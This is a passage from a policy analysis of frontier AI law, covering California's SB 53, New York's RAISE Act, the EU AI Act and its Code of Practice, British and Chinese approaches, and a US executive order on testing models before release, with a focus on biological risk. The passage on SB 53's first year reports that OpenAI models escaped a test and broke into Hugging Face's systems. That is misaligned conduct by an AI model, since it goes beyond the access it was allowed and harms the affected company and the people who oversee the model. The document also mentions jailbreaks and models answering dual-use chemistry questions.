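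4. By the day of release at the latest, it publishes a summary of its assessments and their results. It may redact details to protect public safety, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.
5. If people later come to harm in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident, it reports within California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it alerts a suitable authority within 24 hours.

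New York adds the condition that the developer may not develop, deploy or operate the model there without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest either law comes to requiring a licence, but the statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include anything about whether the model is safe.

The discovery in testing is not itself an incident. Unless it appears in a summary about internal use, the developer does not have to report it to either state before the public learns of it.

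Neither law forbids the company to release the model. No official has to approve the release, no outside body has to test the model, and no minimum level of safeguards applies. The company may even publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. It would violate the law by breaking its own framework, but it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could raise a threshold that its new model had crossed and then release the model. Holding companies to their own frameworks also encourages vague promises, which are harder to break. New York's law is slightly stricter here because it requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail".

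The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that could face it. Bad publicity and the risk of further legislation are probably stronger deterrents.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence, and like other defenders of the law, they don't present it as a complete safety regime. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets government bodies verify what the companies say about them. The need for evidence is a good reason to begin with disclosure, particularly when laboratory evidence on biological uplift is so thin. But verification under the law is weak,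 because California's emergency office receives summaries rather than the underlying test results and is given no power to inspect a company or run its own tests. Singer and colleagues say that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York's office can at least adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements.

### The first year under SB 53

The first prominent test of the incident rules involved hacking rather than biology. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the narrower law a mistake. The incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, according to Herbosch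 (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The same gap exists for biology. If a user got dangerous help from a model and the police arrested him before anyone fell ill, neither law would clearly require the developer to report it, because nobody had been hurt. A government would learn more about the danger from such a near miss than from most written tests, and would learn it while there was still time to act.

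In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerns the law's central rule, that a company must keep its own published promises. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and an outside group cannot force a case. California has not yet published an official count of incidents. Its first summary is due in January 2027 and will be anonymised.

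### What the compute threshold leaves out

A compute threshold works as a legal boundary only if dangerous models take a lot of computation to train. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of these models set performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Outsiders had assumed much larger numbers; days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had estimated that leading frontier models used roughly 10²⁷ operations.

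Both statutes count the computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore can't avoid coverage by training a small model and doing most of the training afterwards. Counting the later stages does not bring the Claude models over the threshold, because Anthropic's figure already includes them, according to a clarification on Twitter cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

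It is less clear how the count treats a series of related models. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the company then continues training that model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the natural reading of the statute is that all of these operations count, so the successor, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch with better methods and again uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The statute does not say whether a much larger model's computation counts when the new model is trained on its output. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish how many Claude models would be covered on the broadest reading.

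Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer. The definition includes anyone who "has trained" even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan said only that *most* of the 2026 models fell below it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too.

Most of the duties, however, apply to individual models, which limits how much the company's status matters. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, and the transparency report is due when it releases one. Incident reports are also required only for frontier models, though California encourages them for other foundation models. Anthropic could therefore release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations that gave real help with a biological weapon, and neither law would require it to publish a risk assessment.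 It might well publish one anyway, as it does now, but a false statement in it might not violate either law.

As an exception, California's whistleblower section defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so an employee of a frontier developer could safely report a danger from a smaller model too. Neither law applies to a company that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, even if its models match those of its covered competitors.

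The gap will grow as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that recent advances let developers get the same result with about a third of the computation. If so, a company that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model could now build an equally capable one with 10²⁶, the threshold for coverage. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

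### Revenue, spending and capability as alternatives

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can predict its compute because it plans its training budget in advance, but the figure is hard for outsiders to verify. Until Kaplan's post, they could only guess at the figures for Claude.

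Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold does not become outdated as algorithms improve. It also spares small firms, which is why both laws already include a $500 million revenue threshold alongside the compute threshold. Used alone, a revenue threshold would miss a company with billions from investors but few customers, and it would cover large firms whose models are harmless. A threshold based on research spending avoids the first problem. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

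Lowering the compute threshold alone would cover more companies. Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because its costs could fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to a compute threshold alone but a much weaker one to SB 27's version, because few small developers spend $1 billion a year on research.

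Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons measures the danger more directly than counting the compute used to train it. One possible measure of capability is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for limits on AI development. According to the post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Kaplan considers it a far better measure of capability than total compute, but warns that companies could game it and that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Anthropic therefore prefers several measures together, including tests of the finished model and independent evaluators with access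 to the company's internal processes.

If capability tests determined whether the law applied, nobody would know the answer until the model existed, and a company that wanted to avoid coverage could test the model half-heartedly. It would be better to cover companies based on their spending or revenue, and use capability to determine which of their models need strong safeguards. California could make part of this change with a small amendment applying its reporting duties to a covered company's other highly capable foundation models, as the whistleblower section in effect already does.

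### The federal attempt to override state laws

Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. The order also tied some federal broadband money to states' AI policies. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

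The order could not cancel either state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would set a single national framework and override conflicting state rules.

Supporters of an override argue that developers sell the same model in every state and cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. They say that start-ups have fewer lawyers to handle the differences, and that one large state can end up setting policy for the whole country. They also fear the burden will slow American companies in their competition with China.

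The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for these two laws than for state AI regulation in general. New York rewrote its act to match California's definitions, and both states can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adding new rules on catastrophic risk. Still, the two laws set different deadlines, only New York requires registration, and the similarity may not last. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, New York's office can write further regulations, and SB 27 would take California's rules well beyond those of other states.

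Opponents of a federal override answer that Congress has offered nothing to replace the state laws. Federal examination of models before release is voluntary, so an override without new duties would leave developers' handling of biological risk mostly to company promises and foreign law. Singer and colleagues add that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a national law. The opponents' position seems stronger while there is no federal statute. It would be much weaker if Congress enacted duties at least as strict, because a biological attack would cross state borders and one competent national regulator could do more than several state offices.

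In December 2026, SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was weeks from taking effect. Congress had passed no general law to replace them. Anthropic had given some congressional offices a draft federal safety bill in the autumn, which Mowshowitz (2026) criticised in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for federal legislation in November.

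## The European Union's AI Act, with Britain and China for comparison

Most of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers *general-purpose* models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on the developers of those "with systemic risk". These duties, the Act's strictest for models, apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations if its developer offers it in the EU, even though the frontier laws of California and New York don't cover a model of that size.

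### Which models carry the extra duties

*Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. A developer that knows its model will exceed the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can change the threshold itself as training methods improve, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its statute.

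The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU, for example through effects on public health or security. The duties do not mention biological weapons, but the Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, particularly the ways a model could make such weapons easier to develop or obtain.

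Specialised biology models are a harder case. The developer of the protein model ESM3 used about 10²⁴ operations to train its largest version, a tenth of what would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could designate it anyway, and an annex to the Act gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider. But only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the legal sense, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a criterion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* finds the Act's wording ambiguous and concludes, based on what the law should achieve, that it would be desirable for the developers of such models to bear the duties. Under the current guidelines, however, a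 model that produces only proteins is more likely to fall outside the general-purpose category.

### From a legal duty to a sequence of steps

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain.

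The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in much of this. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first covers accidents as well as attacks. It also covers models that make an attack easier to carry out and models that make a successful attack more destructive.

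| Step | What a signatory does | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sets out its methods, thresholds and lines of responsibility, and gives the AI Office a copy | Defines the level of biological ability that calls for stronger safeguards |
| Identification | Considers the four named risks and looks for others | Describes who might misuse the model and at which stage of an attack it could help them |
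| Analysis | Tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be | Runs written tests, expert red-teaming or an uplift study |
| Acceptance | Compares the result with its own criteria, with a safety margin, and decides whether to proceed | Delays a release because the remaining risk is too high |
| Mitigation | Adds safety and security measures | Filters training data, adds safeguard classifiers or limits who has access |
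| Report | Sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release | Explains why the remaining biological risk is acceptable |
| After release | Monitors the model and reports serious incidents | Reports a death within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious harm to health within 15 |

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. CSET describes the process as a cycle that a developer goes through before releasing a model in the EU or significantly updating it, and repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, the decision whether to proceed also covers developing and using a model, so a signatory may have to stop work on a dangerous model before anyone outside the company sees it.

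California's law allows a company to raise a threshold that its new model has crossed. Doing so would be riskier in the EU, because the Act itself requires the company to mitigate systemic risk, whatever its framework says. The Commission can decide that the new threshold is too lax, but it would have to argue this case by case, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a number for acceptable biological risk, and no official has to approve a model before its release.

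The Code also addresses who inside a company is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. A company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A biosecurity team that has to compete with product teams for computing power may test a model less thoroughly than it planned.

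The Act's incident reporting rules have much the same gap as California's, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to health. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The AI Office could still learn of a near miss, because a signatory must update its model report when it has grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

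### Who signed, and what the Commission can now enforce

By August 2025, the European Commission (2025) had listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that concerns biological risk. Meta had refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Around the start of enforcement, the Commission's help desk for the Act said that most of the relevant developers had signed.

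A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It can also expect more requests for information. Signing gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, but does not prove that the company complies.

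The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Finally, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

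The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Requesting information is the mildest of the EU's enforcement powers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to use the others as well. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations,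 for example on test results and the use of computing power.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to cover hacking, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology. The Office has hired a consortium to develop biological evaluations and monitor how AI might widen access to dangerous biological agents. The consortium includes SecureBio (2026), the biosecurity organisation whose staff helped to reanalyse the trial with 153 novices.

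The European Commission's guidance gives developers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extension covers o3 and Claude Opus 4, both used by participants in the trial, but none of the more capable models released since.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not alter these arrangements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its main effects were to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and reduce paperwork for smaller firms. The European Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and there are none in the article on which models have systemic risk or in *Article 53*, which sets out the duties that apply to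 all general-purpose models. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk.

A large developer has the same duties for an open-weight model as for a closed one. The remedies are much less useful for open-weight models, however, because an order to withdraw one from the EU market would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

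### Does the research exemption protect biologists?

The Act, as marked up with its amendments by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts AI models specifically developed and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". In most cases this does not help a biologist who uses a model for her research, because the exemption depends on why the developer made the model.

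If a biologist asks Claude or ChatGPT to explain a failed experiment, the Act still applies to those models because Anthropic and OpenAI made them for general use. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that using an AI system for research doesn't by itself exempt the system. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, also reads the research exemption as narrow. The biologist has no duties under Article 55, so she doesn't need an exemption from it. She may want a model with fewer safeguards, but the exemption gives her no right to one.

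The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but lets them decide how. It does not order them to refuse ordinary questions about biology. A company that blocks many harmless requests to be sure of stopping a few dangerous ones has chosen to do so, although the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to be that cautious.

The exemption applies most clearly when a university laboratory trains its own protein model and uses it only for research. The case is less clear if the laboratory publishes the model, because it cannot guarantee what others will do with it. Selling the model to drug companies might still count as research and development, but the more uses the seller offers, the harder it is to say that research is the sole purpose.

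A laboratory might instead adapt an open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would normally become the legal developer of a new general-purpose model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times what went into ESM3 and far more than a university biology department is likely to have. Most academic users who fine-tune a model therefore avoid a developer's obligations without needing the research exemption.

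It is less clear whether the Act covers verified access, in which a company loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A company could argue that a version offered only to verified biologists is exempt because it exists solely for research. The argument looks weak, because that version is nearly the same as a model made for general use. Accepting it would also exempt the least protected version of a dangerous model, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

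### GovAI's criticism of the biological assessments

Even where the Act clearly applies, developers have a lot of freedom in how they assess biological risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the AI policy institute GovAI in October 2026, identifies three problems this causes. Regulators cannot easily compare one company's results with another's. Developers have focused on assessing the standard public version of a model and have assessed other versions, such as verified-access ones, less consistently. Regulators also have limited information about how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release.

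How much a model appears to help novices depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools available in 2021, 20% with today's web search, 25% with a free open-weight model and 30% with a company's new model. The company could truthfully report that its model triples the success rate, raises it by half or raises it by a fifth. All three comparisons are in use. OpenAI's framework compares models with the tools of 2021, the trial with 153 novices compared them with the internet of 2025, and Reflection compared its Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3. Differences in the choice of statistic, such as a ratio of success rates or a ratio of odds, make results even harder to compare.

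Each baseline is reasonable. The oldest one shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, and the open-weight one shows what this particular release would add. But a regulator who receives only one of these figures from each company cannot tell which model is more dangerous. GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standardised format. This seems the easiest of its recommendations to carry out and probably the most useful, since companies would mostly be reporting more fully what they have already measured. The Office should standardise the baseline, the type of participant and the statistic, but not require one particular test, which newer models might soon make obsolete.

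The recommendation to evaluate verified-access versions separately is also well founded. People with such access tend to be skilled, so the relevant risks are what the model adds to an expert's abilities and what an attacker could do with a stolen account. An assessment of the public version does not measure either risk, because much of the case for releasing that version may rest on safeguards that the verified-access version lacks.

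GovAI's other three priorities concern what a company does with its results. The company should report how well its safeguards prevent biological misuse and withstand attack. It should decide in advance which safeguard each capability threshold triggers. And it should set up procedures to monitor biological risk after release, pass worrying findings up to people who can act on them, and report incidents. There is not yet much to standardise on safeguards. An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether they are effective or to compare them across models.

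A developer with one public version and two verified-access versions might then have to run three sets of tests for a release that now needs one. Written tests are easy to repeat. Attacking the safeguards of each version takes skilled biologists and security specialists, who are scarce, and a laboratory trial for each version is not feasible, given the time and money the 2025 trial took. Closer monitoring after release also means that companies would look more often at scientists' questions, some of which are confidential or commercially valuable. The largest developers can handle the extra work and expense, but the burden would be heavier for a smaller company like Mistral, which faces the same duties once a model crosses the threshold.

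The Commission's Joint Research Centre has suggested limiting the cost by using a model's capabilities and safety benchmark results to decide whether it needs the most rigorous and expensive evaluations. In biology, a verified-access version might need a full assessment only if the underlying model had come close to a threshold, which would spare most versions.

The Office would also have more to read. Detailed reports on where safeguards fail are useful to an attacker, so collecting them from every company in one place would create a new target. The Act requires officials to keep such material confidential, but a uniform format should still require no more technical detail than a regulator needs. GovAI belongs to the consortium that works on biological risk for the AI Office, so it is close to the subject but also has some professional interest in more evaluation. Some of its nine recommendations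 would need new guidance or a revised Code before they could take effect.

### Britain: testing without a statute

Britain is better known than the EU for its expertise in testing models, but it has far less power to demand access to them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, including biological ones, with the companies' cooperation. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, the institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act if the institute considers its model more dangerous than the company does.

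If the institute found that a new model could guide a novice through work with a known pathogen, it could warn the company and ministers, but it currently has no power to stop the release. This arrangement has advantages, though only as long as companies remain willing to cooperate. A company may show more to an expert partner than to an official who can fine it, and the institute can change its tests without waiting for new rules. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports and halt a deployment, and makes recommendations on each. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and notes that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

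British users probably gain something from the AI Act anyway, because developers tend to sell the same model with the same safeguards across Europe. But the confidential reports on biological risk go to Brussels, so the British government does not get the same information.

The British government's main new step on biology is a defensive one, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it announced in October 2026. The lab is an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share consists largely of credits for using their models, along with computing power, technical support and verified access. Better detection and faster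 vaccines would help against both natural outbreaks and attacks, whether or not an attacker had used AI. But the lab places no duty on any developer, and it makes part of Britain's biological defence depend on two companies that a future British law would have to regulate.

### China: named risks, few binding duties

China has regulated public AI services since 2023, requiring security assessments and registration for many chatbots. Those rules mainly govern the content that services may provide to the public. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in 2025, addresses biological weapons more explicitly. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the safety risks in the framework include loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and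 missile weapons. The framework also calls for adversarial training, in which developers train a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards.

Like the EU's Code, the framework begins by naming the risk. But it is guidance, and does not give a regulator the power to fine a developer for a poor biological assessment. A 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added a legally binding article on AI safety, but its terms are general.

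China has signalled that it will issue more AI legislation and standards. Their effect on biological risk will depend on whether they require testing and reporting for the framework's categories.

For the rest of the world, the most important part of such a law would be its treatment of open-weight models. The House of Commons committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release these models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Adversarial training offers limited protection because anyone who downloads a model can weaken its effects with further training. The law would therefore have to specify what a developer must establish about biological risk before releasing a model's weights.

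## The US executive order on testing models before release

The US government can examine some frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent. President Trump set up the main process for this in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Models qualify based on their hacking ability, so one that is dangerous only in biology could be left out. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, works on biological tests separately, under voluntary agreements with developers.

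### From a secret benchmark to 30 days of access

Most of the order concerns the defence of government computer networks, but Section 3 matters to developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models reach that level. The director must consult White House advisers, the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards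 and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners";
3. work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

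If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of partner banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, 30 days earlier. That window ends when the partners get the model, so officials may have it for longer than 30 days before the public gets it. The order sets no window for a developer that publishes its model's weights without first giving the model to partners.

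Section 3 does not give officials the power to delay a release, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also does not require developers to act on a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

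### Why hacking came first

The order followed fears about hacking that arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced cyber abilities. Officials then met technology companies to discuss the danger and considered having the Pentagon test models for government use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The version he signed in June was narrower, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep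 the country's lead in AI.

There are also practical reasons to start with hacking. A model can attack a practice network without human help, and its testers can see whether it got in. Testing whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus takes people, a laboratory and weeks of work. Early access also helps defenders more against hacking than against biological threats. A bank that gets a model a month early can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, but a month is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

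A model that scores below the NSA's threshold for hacking is not a covered frontier model, even if it gives novices real help with a known pathogen, so the framework does not give the government 30 days with it. This is unlikely to happen often with the strongest general models, which tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so the cyber test probably covers many of the models that a biological test would. The gap is more serious for specialised biology models such as Evo 2, and for general models that a company has trained further on biology.

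Even when a model is covered, the order doesn't direct anyone to check its biological abilities. But it doesn't limit what officials may test during the 30 days, so they could run biological tests if the developer agreed.

### What CAISI does about biology

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which named biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as areas where frontier models might pose new national security risks. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of these risks in partnership with developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise. Its biosecurity section called for CAISI and the national security agencies to build such evaluations and keep them up to date. The plan is a policy statement and does not require any company to submit a model.

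CAISI therefore depends on agreements. In 2024, then called the AI Safety Institute, it arranged access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. The Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House pressed Meta to join the next month.

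The government renamed the centre again in autumn 2026. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It can also draw on a taskforce on AI and national security, which NIST says had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, including the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, and the NSA. The taskforce therefore already brings together the people who would have to cooperate on a biological counterpart to the NSA's benchmark.

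CAISI has published more about how to test for biological risk than about what its tests have found. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), CAISI's draft guidelines from January 2025, includes an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. A newer draft on evaluating uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. If the final version recommends a common baseline, American companies' results would be easier to compare. GovAI wants the same for companies under the EU's AI Act.

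The most detailed recent example of CAISI's work on weapons risks is in chemistry. Scale AI developed a test called DualChem under a research agreement with the centre and let the government choose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale ran about 30 frontier models on its 600 dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one. A similar test in biology would be useful because it would examine a model's judgement as well as its knowledge.

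Results for American models are scarcer. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, covering biology among other subjects. Officials have since told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carry out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some publication has continued, and NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August. But CAISI does not appear to have published biological results for the leading American models of late 2026, so outsiders have to rely on the developers' own reports.

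### The framework stays secret

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, described the framework as tests of hacking capabilities and reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House planned to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

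The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There has been no sign of publication since, and the government has not announced that it has widened the framework to biology. The secret text could include biological tests, but everything officials have said in public is about hacking.

### Is the scheme really voluntary?

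Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. In practice, the public lost access to both models for a time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had apparently prompted the controls. It objected that the government had made the decision without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

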